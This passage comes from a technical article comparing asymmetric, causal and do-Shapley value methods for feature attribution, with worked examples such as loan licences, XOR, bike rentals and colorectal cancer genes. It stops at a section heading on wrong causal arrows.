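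Sex had a small score when Frye and colleagues averaged over all orders, but when the four causes came first it had the largest score of any feature, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy here means the chance of a correct answer if each label is picked at random with the probability the network predicts. A network that ignored every feature would score about 64% by this measure, so 3 points is a sizeable share of what the features add. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts a good deal about marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income.

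The 3 points include every association between sex and those later features, whatever produced it. For example, if the survey had reached married men more easily than married women, the resulting association between sex and marital status would be included too.

Their second experiment tested for discrimination and used a variant of the proximate choice. If women apply more often than men to a competitive department, gender affects admission through the choice of department. Many people would accept that effect as fair, so an auditor wants to know whether gender also matters in some other way. When the department is added before gender, gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

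The experiment used two sets of simulated applicants, with each applicant's gender, department and test score recorded. In both sets, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department. In the fair set, only the department and the test score affected admission, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the unfair set, having a referral also helped, but the data did not record referrals. Two-thirds of men had one, compared with one-third of women. In this set, 64% of men and 36% of women got in, so the admission rates were nearly the same as in the fair set.

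Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset. Ordinary Shapley values are generally nonzero for gender in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. When the department was added first, gender's score vanished for the fair data but not for the unfair data.

This is good evidence that the test can work, since the researchers knew which data were unfair. But in their simulation, no unrecorded factor affected both the choice of department and admission. Ambition, for example, might make people more likely both to choose the competitive department and to be admitted to any department. The choice of department would then be a collider, affected by both gender and ambition. Since few men apply to the competitive department without being ambitious, the men who do apply would tend to be more ambitious than the women. Gender would then help predict admission within the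 department, and the test would indicate discrimination even if the admissions office never considered gender.

In the third experiment, a neural network used one second of a brain recording, divided into 178 time steps, to predict whether the patient was having a seizure. Adding the steps in time order produced asymmetric scores that fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary scores varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. The order explains only part of this contrast, because Frye and colleagues computed the ordinary scores with the marginal rule and the asymmetric ones with the conditional rule.

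They also ran a more direct check. With a single order, the scores of the first t steps add up to the accuracy that the network gains from those steps:

φ(1) + ... + φ(t) = accuracy with steps 1 to t − accuracy with no steps

The accuracies of separate networks trained on only the first t steps closely followed the sums. So an engineer could use the scores to decide how much of the recording to keep without retraining the network many times.

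The importance of the first 25 steps doesn't show that they cause the seizure. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so a seizure is under way either throughout the one-second recording or not at all, and no part of the recording is special. If the steps had been added in reverse order, the importance would presumably have been concentrated at the end.

### An arrow with no effect

The order can change the scores even when the supposed cause has no effect on the other feature. *Causal Shapley Values* shows this with XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. Each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other, so the average output is 1/2. Adding the first feature leaves the average at 1/2, and adding the second determines the output, so the second feature gets all the credit for the change.

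When the output is 1, the first feature to join gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives the ordinary scores, 1/4 and 1/4. If the user adds an arrow from x1 to x2 with a strength of zero, the program and the population don't change, but x1 must now join before x2, so the scores become 0 and 1/2. Reversing the arrow would make them 1/2 and 0.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) helps explain the jump. When two features predict more (or less) together than the sum of what each predicts alone, the ordinary formula divides the difference equally, and the asymmetric formula doesn't. The first feature added gets the credit when both carry the same information, as the course and the licence do, but the last one added gets it in XOR, where the features are informative only in combination. So in XOR the distal choice gives all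 the credit to the supposed effect, although it is meant to favour root causes.

Leaving out arrows that have no effect wouldn't help much, because a very weak effect produces almost the same jump. *Causal Shapley Values* also includes a version of XOR in which x1 and x2 match with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the strength of the arrow. For the input (0, 0), the ordinary conditional scores are equal at every strength, while the asymmetric scores differ by (1 − ε)/2, so the gap is widest when x1 has the least influence on x2. In 2020 simulations with neural networks, each trained on 100 cases, the jump appeared as predicted.

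The scores of 0 and 1/2 correctly show that x1 alone gives no information about the output, and that x2 determines it once x1 is known. But the scores can't measure how much each feature matters to the program, which uses both in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry, calling the method's sensitivity to the amount of prior knowledge "a significant limitation". Frye and colleagues accept that the scores depend on what the user supplies, and say users should add causal information only after an expert has checked it. They see this as a responsibility that comes with the method's flexibility, not as a flaw.

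That answers the objection for users who get the order wrong, but two analysts can disagree without either making a mistake. An analyst who knows that the course leads to the licence will report scores of 0.5 and 0, while one who doesn't will report 0.25 and 0.25. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether the analysts examined different programs or knew different things about the same one.

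Kumar and colleagues also credit the method with solving the problem of duplicated features, provided the user marks the copy as an effect of the original. The copy then scores zero, but the other scores don't automatically return to their old values. In the earlier example, where C is a copy of B, three orders remain, and with equal weights A and B score 8.67 and 3.33 instead of 8 and 4. To get 8 and 4 back, the user could also require the copy to be added last.

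### The right order with the wrong average

Even when the causal order is correct, v(S) is still the model's average output over cases where the values in S are observed. A feature's score is a causal effect only if setting the features in S to those values would give the same average.

They do if the user knows the whole causal graph, every common cause of two features is also a feature, and causes always join before their effects. Each coalition then contains all the causes of its members, so no backdoor path leads out of it, and the average prediction is the same whether the members' values are observed or set. This is why the course's score of 0.5 matched the effect of sending everyone on the course. *Causal Shapley Values* proves a slightly more general result, which also covers groups of features that influence one another, as long as each group's place in the order is known.

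The match no longer holds when two features share a hidden common cause. The same paper gives the example of a model that predicts hours of sleep from obesity and sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Each condition may worsen the other, or a genetic predisposition may lead to both. In both cases, the user can't put one condition first, so the software averages over both orders and returns the ordinary conditional scores.

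Now suppose that the model uses only sleep apnea. If obesity worsens apnea, giving obesity some credit makes sense, because losing weight would change the prediction. If the two conditions share only a genetic cause, losing weight would change neither the apnea nor the prediction. Obesity gets the same score in both cases. *Causal Shapley Values* concludes that choosing the orders and choosing between seeing and setting are separate decisions, and Frye and colleagues changed only the first. Their method uses causal information to order the features, but its value function is still observational.

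In a 2025 comparison, Jullum and colleagues used *shapr* to explain a model of daily bike rentals with seven features. They put the long-term trend first, then two season variables, then four weather variables, which allows 20 of the 128 possible coalitions. They computed asymmetric scores with the conditional rule, and again with interventions in a causal graph where the two season variables share a hidden cause. The results were almost the same, which seems at first to show that the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

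However, the two calculations can differ in only two of the 20 coalitions, those with one season variable but not the other. In the other 18, seeing and setting are equivalent under the graph the researchers assumed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about data in which hidden causes link many of the features. The choice of orders made a larger difference. Both asymmetric versions often gave the season large scores and temperature scores near zero, whereas the ordinary conditional and marginal scores gave temperature more credit.

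Even when observing a feature's value and setting it give the same result, the effect is on the model's prediction and not necessarily on the outcome. *cc-Shapley* describes a model that predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates they ate at breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high reading. The ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

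Adding breakfast before glucose removes this error. Breakfast on its own is unrelated to diabetes in the example, so it scores zero and the glucose reading gets all the credit. That is sensible for a diagnosis, and a higher reading would raise the predicted risk. But glucose is an effect of diabetes in this graph, so lowering the reading wouldn't cure the disease.

### Cancer genes and faster algorithms

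Genes can affect a cancer patient's prospects partly by making the disease more advanced. Genetic data may then seem to add little to a model that already includes the disease's stage. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, used asymmetric scores to study this in 845 people with colorectal cancer. They used gene data, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site to predict how long patients would survive without a relapse.

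They measured performance with the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Their best model scored 0.754. Retraining it without the gene data lowered this only to 0.731, which suggests that genes hardly matter. The Shapley values divide the 0.254 above guessing among the features and give a different impression:

| Feature | All orders | Genes before stage |
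|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The only restriction was that genes join before the stage. In a simpler linear case, van de Wiel and colleagues work out what such a score measures. Let G be a gene variable with an average of zero, let the stage be D = γG plus noise, and let the model predict β1·G + β2·D. The scores are then

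φ(G) = (β1 + β2·γ)·G

φ(D) = β2·(D − γG)

The gene gets credit for its direct effect, β1, and for its effect through the stage, β2·γ. Their sum is the total effect a standard mediation analysis would find. The stage gets credit only for the part of it that the gene doesn't predict.

The rise from 0.130 to 0.173 follows from the order van de Wiel and colleagues chose, so it can't be evidence that the order is right. Most of their genetic variables measured gene activity, which may change as a tumour advances, in which case stage would affect some of those variables. The researchers also didn't know how the genes were causally related to age, gender and tumour site. They warn readers not to interpret asymmetric scores causally without further assumptions.

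Restricting the orders can also make the scores much easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies a graph whose only arrows run from one feature to all the others. Here, computing the ordinary conditional scores exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even for a model that uses a single feature. The asymmetric scores take only polynomial time for models such as decision trees, because the common cause is always added first and the other features are independent once its value is known.

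For larger tree-shaped graphs, they group orders that put the same features before the one they are scoring, since v is the same for the whole group. On a modified version of a standard test network called Child, this reduced 741 billion orders to about 2,000 groups per feature, which their program found in less than a second. When there are too many groups, the program can sample orders instead. With 1,000 sampled orders on the same network, the scores were off by about 8% on average.

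These algorithms don't check whether the arrows are causal. Companeetz and colleagues took their arrows from Bayesian networks, which show statistical dependence and can often show the same dependence with some arrows reversed. They note that using such a network as a causal graph is justified only if it reflects the real causal structure.

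## What do Shapley values computed from a causal graph measure?

Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to choose the order of the features but still fill in missing values by matching. Causal Shapley values keep every order and use the causal graph to fill in the missing values instead. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues introduced them in 2020 in *Causal Shapley Values*, with the value function

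v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the do-operator represents changing a person's features in the world, rather than just the data given to the model. The software sets the features in S to the person's actual values, then works down the causal graph, drawing each remaining feature from its distribution given its causes. The change affects features downstream of S but not those upstream.

The lender's program reads only the licence. If the course leads to the licence, setting either feature to 1 raises the average prediction from 1/2 to 1. The feature set first is credited with the whole increase of 0.5, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a score of 0.25. If the course is only a refresher for licence holders, setting it doesn't change the average prediction, so the course scores 0 and the licence scores 0.5. The conditional rule gives each feature 0.25 in both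 situations.

### Direct and indirect effects

When feature i joins a coalition S, Heskes and colleagues divide the change in v into two parts:

- Direct effect: the program receives the person's actual x_i instead of a random value, while the other missing features keep the distribution they had when only S was set.
- Indirect effect: the other missing features then respond to the change in feature i.

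Under the marginal rule, the distribution of the missing features doesn't depend on the values of the features in the coalition. The indirect effect is therefore always zero, so marginal scores contain only direct effects.

Suppose a program returns 2·x2 and ignores x1. Both features average 0, and among people with a given x1, x2 averages 0.5·x1. For a person with x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, the output is 6 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values divide 6 points between the two features.

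Suppose that x1 causes x2. If x1 joins first, setting it to 4 raises the average of x2 to 2 and the average prediction to 4. So x1 gets 4 points, all of them indirect, and x2 gets the other 2. If x2 joins first, it gets all 6, and x1 can no longer change anything. The averages are 2 for x1 and 4 for x2, whereas the marginal scores are 0 and 6. For a program β·x2, where α is the change in the average of x2 per unit of x1, the causal scores are

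φ(1) = ½·α·β·x1

φ(2) = β·x2 − ½·α·β·x1

Heskes and colleagues object that the marginal rule ignores root causes that act mainly through other features, as genetic markers often do, even though people tend to credit such causes. Unlike Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, they deliberately don't separate a person's true features from the program's inputs, so the two groups answer different questions.

The table gives the scores of x1 and x2 for the same person under four causal structures that could all have produced the same records. Bucur, one of the method's inventors, gives the general version, with symbols instead of numbers, in the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*.

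| Shapley values | x1 causes x2 (chain) | x2 causes x1 (fork) | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other (cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Conditional, all orders | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Conditional, causes first | 4, 2 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Causal, all orders | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 |
| Causal, causes first | 4, 2 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 |

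Setting x1 changes the prediction in the chain and the cycle but not in the other two structures. Only the last two rows give x1 credit in exactly those cases.

The size of the credit is harder to interpret. In the chain, setting x1 to 4 raises the average prediction by 4, but its causal Shapley value is 2, because in half the orders x2 is already fixed, which blocks x1's only route to the program. Adding causes before their effects gives x1 the full 4. Heskes and colleagues think this version may be preferable when the features have a clear order in time, but it is also the version whose scores jump in the XOR example when someone adds an arrow with no effect.

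### Two days at 13 degrees

In 2020, Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and treated the season as a possible cause of the weather. They compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, that had nearly the same temperature (13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius) and nearly the same prediction (6,117 and 6,241 rentals), although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

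The marginal scores were much the same for both days, with almost all the credit going to temperature. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season. The causal Shapley values gave credit to both temperature and season, and they differed between the two days.

The linear chain reproduces this pattern if x1 stands for the season and x2 for the temperature. If x2 stays at 3 and x1 changes from 4 to −4, the marginal scores stay at 0 and 6. The causal scores change from 2 and 4 to −2 and 8, because x2 is now high even though x1 is low.

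Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural of the three, citing psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal for the circumstances. They didn't test this on users, but say that somebody should. Because nobody can set the season, its score describes a hypothetical change rather than an action a bike-rental company could take.

### From the prediction to the outcome

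Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same construction to the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Putting this into the Shapley formula gives do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues use the subscription company to ask how much sales calls, discounts and other factors contribute to a customer's actual renewal. An analyst can run a renewal model on any inputs, but can't observe what the same customer would have done with fewer sales calls, so v(S) has to be computed from records combined with a causal graph.

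If Y is a program's output, do-Shapley and causal Shapley values are the same. If Y is something in the world, they can differ even when the program predicts Y perfectly. Suppose the course leads to the licence and also teaches a skill that makes people repay their loans. Everyone who takes the course repays, and nobody else does. The program that reads the licence then always predicts repayment correctly, even though the licence has no effect on repayment.

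| What v(S) averages | v(empty) | v(course) | v(licence) | v(both) | Score of the course | Score of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual repayment | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Handing out licences without the course would raise the predictions but not the repayments. A reader who took the first row as advice on how to get more loans repaid would waste some effort on licences. Similarly, when a feature is an effect of the outcome, like the glucose reading in the diabetes example, changing it would change the prediction but not the outcome. *cc-Shapley* calls the difference between the two kinds of score in such cases fundamental.

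Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores with four properties, here with Y measured from its average:

- The scores add up to the effect of setting all the features.
- A feature scores zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else is set.
- Two features get the same score if setting either one has the same effect in every combination.
- The scores of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group, in the sense of weighted least squares.

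The approximation can be inaccurate. Suppose the outcome in the linear chain is Y = 2·x2. Setting x1 to 4 raises Y by 4 on average, setting x2 to 3 raises it by 6, and setting both also raises it by 6. The do-Shapley values are 2 for x1 and 4 for x2. Each is 2 lower than the effect of setting that feature alone, because the separate effects add up to 10 but the scores must add up to 6, the effect of setting both.

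Witter, Parafita and colleagues nevertheless write in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the method "strictly isolates the total causal effect" of an intervention on a feature. They suggest reading a score as a statement such as "Prescribing prednisone decreased reported pain by two marks". In the linear chain, reading x1's score this way would give half its true effect. The score also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Jung and colleagues let the analyst divide the credit among only some of the variables, and if x1 is the only one included, its score is 4.

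### Giving the credit to arrows

In *Shapley Flow* (2020), Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (a co-inventor of SHAP) also object that causal Shapley values give a feature less credit merely because the graph includes variables downstream of it. They propose scoring the graph's arrows instead of the features.

Their method compares the person with a reference case. Each arrow in the graph carries the value of one variable to the next. Until the software switches an arrow on, the variable at its end keeps using the reference value. The software follows one path at a time from a root of the graph to the program, and credits the resulting change in the output to every arrow on that path. It then averages the credit each arrow receives over the different orders in which it could follow the paths.

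In the linear chain, x1 = 4 accounts for 2 of the 3 units of x2, and the remaining unit comes from other causes. With a reference case of all zeros, the arrows get these scores:

| Arrow | Score |
|---|---|
| x1 → x2 | 4 |
| Other causes → x2 | 2 |
| x1 → program | 0 |
| x2 → program | 6 |

The credit that enters x2 equals the credit that leaves it. The arrows into the program give the marginal scores, 0 and 6, and the arrows out of the root causes give the asymmetric scores, 4 and 2. A reader can see both sets of scores instead of a compromise between them. However, the scores no longer form a single list that adds up to the prediction, since the same 6 points appear at two stages.

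In 2020, Wang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements of 9,932 people. When the model was linear, their method recovered every direct and indirect effect without error. But they computed the true effects from the same graph, which they call an oversimplification, so this result only checks the arithmetic.

For one person in their non-linear model, age scored 0.10 under the marginal rule, 0.16 under the asymmetric method and −0.26 under the conditional rule, as though being older protected against death. The negative score arose because the person's magnesium level was typical of someone older. When magnesium was added before age, the conditional rule implied a higher age, so adding the actual age lowered the predicted risk.

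Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also treat arrows as the players, but their method, DAG-SHAP, gives one score per feature. An edge intervention fixes the value that one arrow carries without changing the other arrows from the same feature. DAG-SHAP adds every arrow into a feature before any arrow out of it. It averages each arrow's contribution over the orders that follow this rule, then scores each feature by summing the averages for the arrows that leave it.

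In the linear chain this gives 4 and 2, the same as adding causes first, but the results can differ when features interact. The asymmetric method adds a cause all at once, before its effects, so it never measures what the cause's direct arrow contributes once the effect is in place. Edge interventions allow the direct arrow to be added after the effect. They also reduce the XOR problem but don't remove it. When the output is 1, adding an arrow of zero strength from x1 to x2 changes the scores from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3, a smaller change than in the asymmetric scores.

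Sun and colleagues report much smaller errors for their method than for four others. With a neural network trained on census data, for example, its average error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values and 0.29 for marginal ones. But they built the benchmark by giving each arrow its own copy of the feature and then scoring the copies with causes first. The benchmark therefore rests on the assumption that arrows should be separate players, which favours their method.

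They also left Shapley Flow out of the comparison because, they said, it gives a feature in the middle of the graph no credit for what it adds itself. Wang and colleagues had addressed this in their health data by adding an arrow to each feature from its own unexplained variation, like the "other causes" in the table above.

### What a variable adds by itself

Suppose train A is late, train B waits for A, and train C waits for B. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use this example to distinguish two measures of how much B contributes to C's delay. The first is the delay that C would avoid if B ran on time, which includes any delay B passes on from A. The second, B's intrinsic contribution, counts only the delay that B adds.

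Measuring a variable's intrinsic contribution starts with writing each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Substituting these equations into one another gives the target as a function of the noise terms alone. A variable's intrinsic contribution is how much knowing its noise term reduces uncertainty about the target, averaged with the Shapley formula. In the linear chain, the output 2·x2 equals x1 + 2·u, where u is the noise term of x2. If x1 has variance 4 and u has variance 1, the output has variance 8, and each feature contributes 4 of that. These numbers describe variation across a population, so they don't explain any one person's prediction.

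To intervene on a variable for this measure, the analyst draws a new value from the variable's natural distribution given its causes. This leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged, unlike the usual intervention, which forces the variable to a fixed value.

A feature's intrinsic contribution and its causal Shapley value can differ when the feature is an exact copy of another. If everyone who takes the course gets the licence and nobody else does, the licence has no noise of its own, so its intrinsic contribution to the prediction is zero. Its causal Shapley value is 0.25, because setting the licence alone would change the prediction. Janzing and colleagues compare this to a document written by several authors in turn, where the second author contributed only one section but could also have corrected the first. They accept both measures and choose between them based on the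 question being asked, which seems right here too. For example, the intrinsic measure leaves out the influence of an official who can grant licences to people who haven't taken the course.

Computing intrinsic contributions requires more knowledge than the other methods do, because two sets of equations can share the same graph and produce the same data yet give different contributions.

### Do impossible inputs disappear?

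*Causal SHAP* (2025) proposes drawing the missing features from a causal graph to prevent impossible inputs. On the two-copy data, this prevents them only for some graphs. The table shows causal Shapley values at (1, 1) for the program x1 + 10·x1·(1 − x2), which returns 11 for the impossible input (1, 0) and 0 for the other impossible input, (0, 1).

| Why the features match | Impossible inputs used | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
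|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | (1, 0) | 2.75 | −2.25 |
| A hidden common cause | Both | 3 | −2.5 |
| Each affects the other | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When one feature causes another, setting the cause also changes the effect, so their values still match, but setting the effect doesn't change the cause, so their values can disagree. They can also disagree when the features share a hidden common cause, because setting one doesn't change the other. Heskes and colleagues prove that if hidden common causes explain all the dependence among the features, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones and so have the same problem with mismatched feature values.

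Scoring the graph's arrows doesn't avoid this problem. If x1 causes x2 and the reference case is (0, 0), Shapley Flow scores the arrow from x1 to the program 6 and the arrow from x1 to x2 −5. It does so because at one point the program receives the new x1 with the old x2.

Some of these inputs become possible if somebody intervenes, as when a second school starts awarding the licence, but others remain impossible whatever anyone does. For example, the health data of Wang and colleagues include pulse pressure, the difference between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Nobody can change pulse pressure without changing at least one of the other two, except by entering an incorrect value in the data.

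Adding causes before their effects avoids impossible inputs if the graph is complete and no hidden cause links the features, because the filled-in values then follow the distribution in the data. Structure-preserving interventions also avoid impossible inputs, but neither method measures what would happen if someone got the licence without the course. An analyst could instead discard unrealistic inputs, as Taufiq and colleagues do, but on the two-copy data the scores would then be the same whichever way the arrow points.

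The difficulty is worse for do-Shapley values because there is no program to run on the missing combinations. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* assumes every combination of values has a positive probability, which is false for the two-copy data. The repayment example had an answer only because it stipulated that the licence has no effect. A lender with only the records couldn't know whether people with a licence and no course would repay.

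## Can causal Shapley values be computed when the causal graph is uncertain?

The examples in the last section all started from a known causal graph. Someone who has only a table of records faces three obstacles. They may not know which way the arrows in the graph point. Even with the right graph, a hidden common cause can make it impossible to work out an effect from the data. And even if they can work out every effect, there may be too many coalitions to evaluate.

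### Three graphs for the same records

Suppose a program returns 2·x3 and ignores the features x1 and x2. All three features follow bell curves with an average of 0 and the same spread. Among people with a given value of x1, the average x2 is half that value, and vice versa. The same holds for x2 and x3, and x1 is related to x3 only through x2. For a person with x1 = 6, x2 = 5 and x3 = 3, the program returns 6. Three causal graphs fit this data equally well but give different causal Shapley values.

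| Causal graph | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → x2 → x3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x1 ← x2 → x3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| x1 ← x2 ← x3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. According to *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unconnected causes, and most observational datasets don't determine a unique graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives an example in which the effect of one variable on another is either zero or the product of two coefficients, depending on which of three equivalent graphs is true. Choosing between equivalent graphs requires other information, such as an experiment or the order of events in time.

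### Ordering groups instead of features

Heskes and colleagues designed their method for users who know only part of the order. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and marks each group as confounded or not. The result is called a chain graph. To compute v(S), the software goes through the groups in order and draws the missing features in each:

- In a confounded group, a hidden common cause links the features, so setting one doesn't affect the others. The software draws the missing features given the earlier groups only.
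- In a group that isn't confounded, the features influence one another. The software draws the missing features given the earlier groups and the features already set in the same group.

With all the features in a single group, the first option gives the marginal rule and the second gives the conditional rule.

In their 2020 bike-rental model, Heskes and colleagues grouped the season variables and marked them as confounded. They also grouped the weather variables but marked them as not confounded, explaining that they had no idea how to represent the relations among them. Jullum and colleagues provide the same options in *shapr*, which works out a separate sequence of draws for each coalition.

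But both marks are causal assumptions, and neither means "unknown". The weather group contains both the temperature and how warm it feels, so leaving it unconfounded implies that changing how warm it feels would change the temperature. Marking the season variables, which are the sine and cosine of the time of year, as confounded lets the software set one and draw the other at random, which can produce a pair that matches no day of the year. Neither option fits a group whose features influence one another and also share a hidden cause. The method also assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups.

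### When the right graph is not enough

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine its value. Witter and colleagues, in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give an example that isn't. A hidden variable U determines X, so that X = U, and both X and U may affect Y. Consider two possible worlds:

- World A: Y = X − U + noise
- World B: Y = noise

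X always equals U in the records, so X − U is zero and the two worlds produce the same data. But setting X to 1 raises Y by 1 on average in world A and has no effect in world B. Suppose a program reads Y and returns it unchanged. For a person with X = 1 and Y = 1, the causal Shapley value of X is then 0.5 in world A and 0 in world B.

Hidden causes don't always make an effect unidentifiable. The ID algorithm checks whether an effect is identifiable in a given graph. Until recently, an analyst had to run it on each new coalition during the calculation, and a late failure could invalidate all the earlier work. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the effect of setting each feature by itself. If a coalition's effect is unidentifiable, the same pattern of hidden causes makes the effect of at least one single feature unidentifiable too. With 20 features, the analyst therefore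 runs 20 checks instead of about a million. If one fails, the analyst needs stronger assumptions or additional variables.

The check depends on the graph having the right hidden causes as well as the right arrows. If the analyst leaves U out of the example's graph, the effect of X passes the check and is calculated as zero, which is wrong in world A.

### Coalitions that share a value

In the chain x1 → x2 → x3 → Y, where the output Y is 2·x3, setting x3 fixes Y regardless of x1 and x2. Setting x2 likewise makes x1 irrelevant, so the eight coalitions have only four distinct values.

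| Coalitions | v(S) for the person above |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| {x1} | 3 |
| {x2}, {x1, x2} | 5 |
| {x3}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3}, {x1, x2, x3} | 6 |

The Shapley formula then simplifies to

φ(1) = v(1)/3

φ(2) = v(2)/2 − v(1)/6

φ(3) = v(3) − v(2)/2 − v(1)/6

which gives the scores 1, 2 and 3. The smallest coalition in each row of the table is irreducible, meaning that each of its members has a path to Y that avoids the other members. A chain of d features has d + 1 irreducible sets, counting the empty one. If every feature has its own arrow into Y, all 2^d coalitions are irreducible and there is nothing to save.

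Witter and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every irreducible set without checking every coalition, and then computes the exact scores. In graphs learned from 156 real datasets, the number of irreducible sets was often well below 2^d, the total number of coalitions. If there are still too many to evaluate, a second algorithm samples coalitions while avoiding those whose values are already known. Its error fell to practically zero once it could evaluate every irreducible set, while standard estimators still had errors with twice as many evaluations.

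In 2025, Parafita and colleagues used irreducible sets to avoid repeated calculations in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. In random graphs, the share of coalitions they had to evaluate approached the probability that an arrow connects any two variables, so when that probability was 0.1, they could skip about 90% of the coalitions. The reduction can be much smaller when the software only samples the coalitions. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, their method took 21 minutes instead of 26.

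These savings are least useful for explaining a program's predictions, because every input the program uses has its own arrow into the output. If the analyst scores only those inputs, no coalition reduces to a smaller one. Parafita and colleagues reply that a model shouldn't use inputs that don't cause the outcome, or that affect it only through other inputs. But a diagnostic model can usefully include a patient's blood glucose, against this rule, because an effect of a disease can help detect it.

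Their main contribution is a way to calculate v(S) for a real outcome. The earlier approach was to derive a formula for each coalition and train models to estimate its terms. For instance, in a graph where age affects education and salary, the formula for the effect of setting education takes the average salary at that education level for each age, then averages these over everyone's ages. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model, in which each variable has a function that computes it from its causes and random noise. To set a variable, they replace its function with a fixed value. If an effect is identifiable, every causal model that has the right graph and reproduces the data's distribution gives the same answer, even if its functions differ from the real ones.

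An experiment repeated 30 times on simulated data compared each model's estimates with the known do-Shapley values. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate estimates, and a simple linear model did poorly. All the models had the correct causal graph, so the experiment tested the effect of errors in the fitted functions but not of errors in the graph.

### Learning the graph from data

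Ng and colleagues, in *Causal SHAP* (2025), try to learn the graph from data instead of getting it from an expert. They use the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. Next it looks for colliders, which are variables that two others both point to. If smoking and stress are each connected to coffee, and are independent overall but related among people who drink the same amount of coffee, the arrows from both must point to coffee. Further rules settle some of the remaining directions and leave the others open.

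Ng and colleagues use a second algorithm, IDA, to estimate the strength of each arrow by regression in the graphs that remain possible, and then average the estimates. They multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and add the products to get that feature's strength. Finally, they compute causal Shapley values from the learned graph, multiply each by the feature's share of the total strength, and rescale the results to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

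The multiplication counts a feature's strength twice. Suppose a model is 2·x1 + x2, its features are independent with an average of 0, and the algorithms find the correct graph and the correct strengths, 2 and 1. When both features equal 1, the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are all 2 and 1, but Causal SHAP gives 2.4 and 0.6. When x1 = 1 and x2 = −3, the other methods give 2 and −3, but Causal SHAP gives −4 and 3 because its rescaling reverses both signs.

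In one test of Causal SHAP, smoking and stress both raised the simulated risk of lung cancer and led people to drink coffee, which had no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm found the correct graph. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, whereas Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking and stress, 5.35 and 0.26, were close to the 5.22 and 0.25 that ordinary SHAP gives when coffee is left out.

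This graph was easy to learn because smoking and stress are independent and the colliders determine the direction of every arrow. Coffee's score of zero is correct only for the disease. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule, so its score of 1.95 indicates that the model did use the coffee entry.

Ng and colleagues also tested Causal SHAP on two medical datasets whose true graphs are unknown. They gave a model the features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the conditional rule. For colorectal cancer, it reached 0.6271, against 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. Results varied by around 0.02 between runs, so these differences mean little. A method can also do well on this test by ranking predictive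 features highly, whether or not they cause the disease.

### How much damage a wrong arrow does

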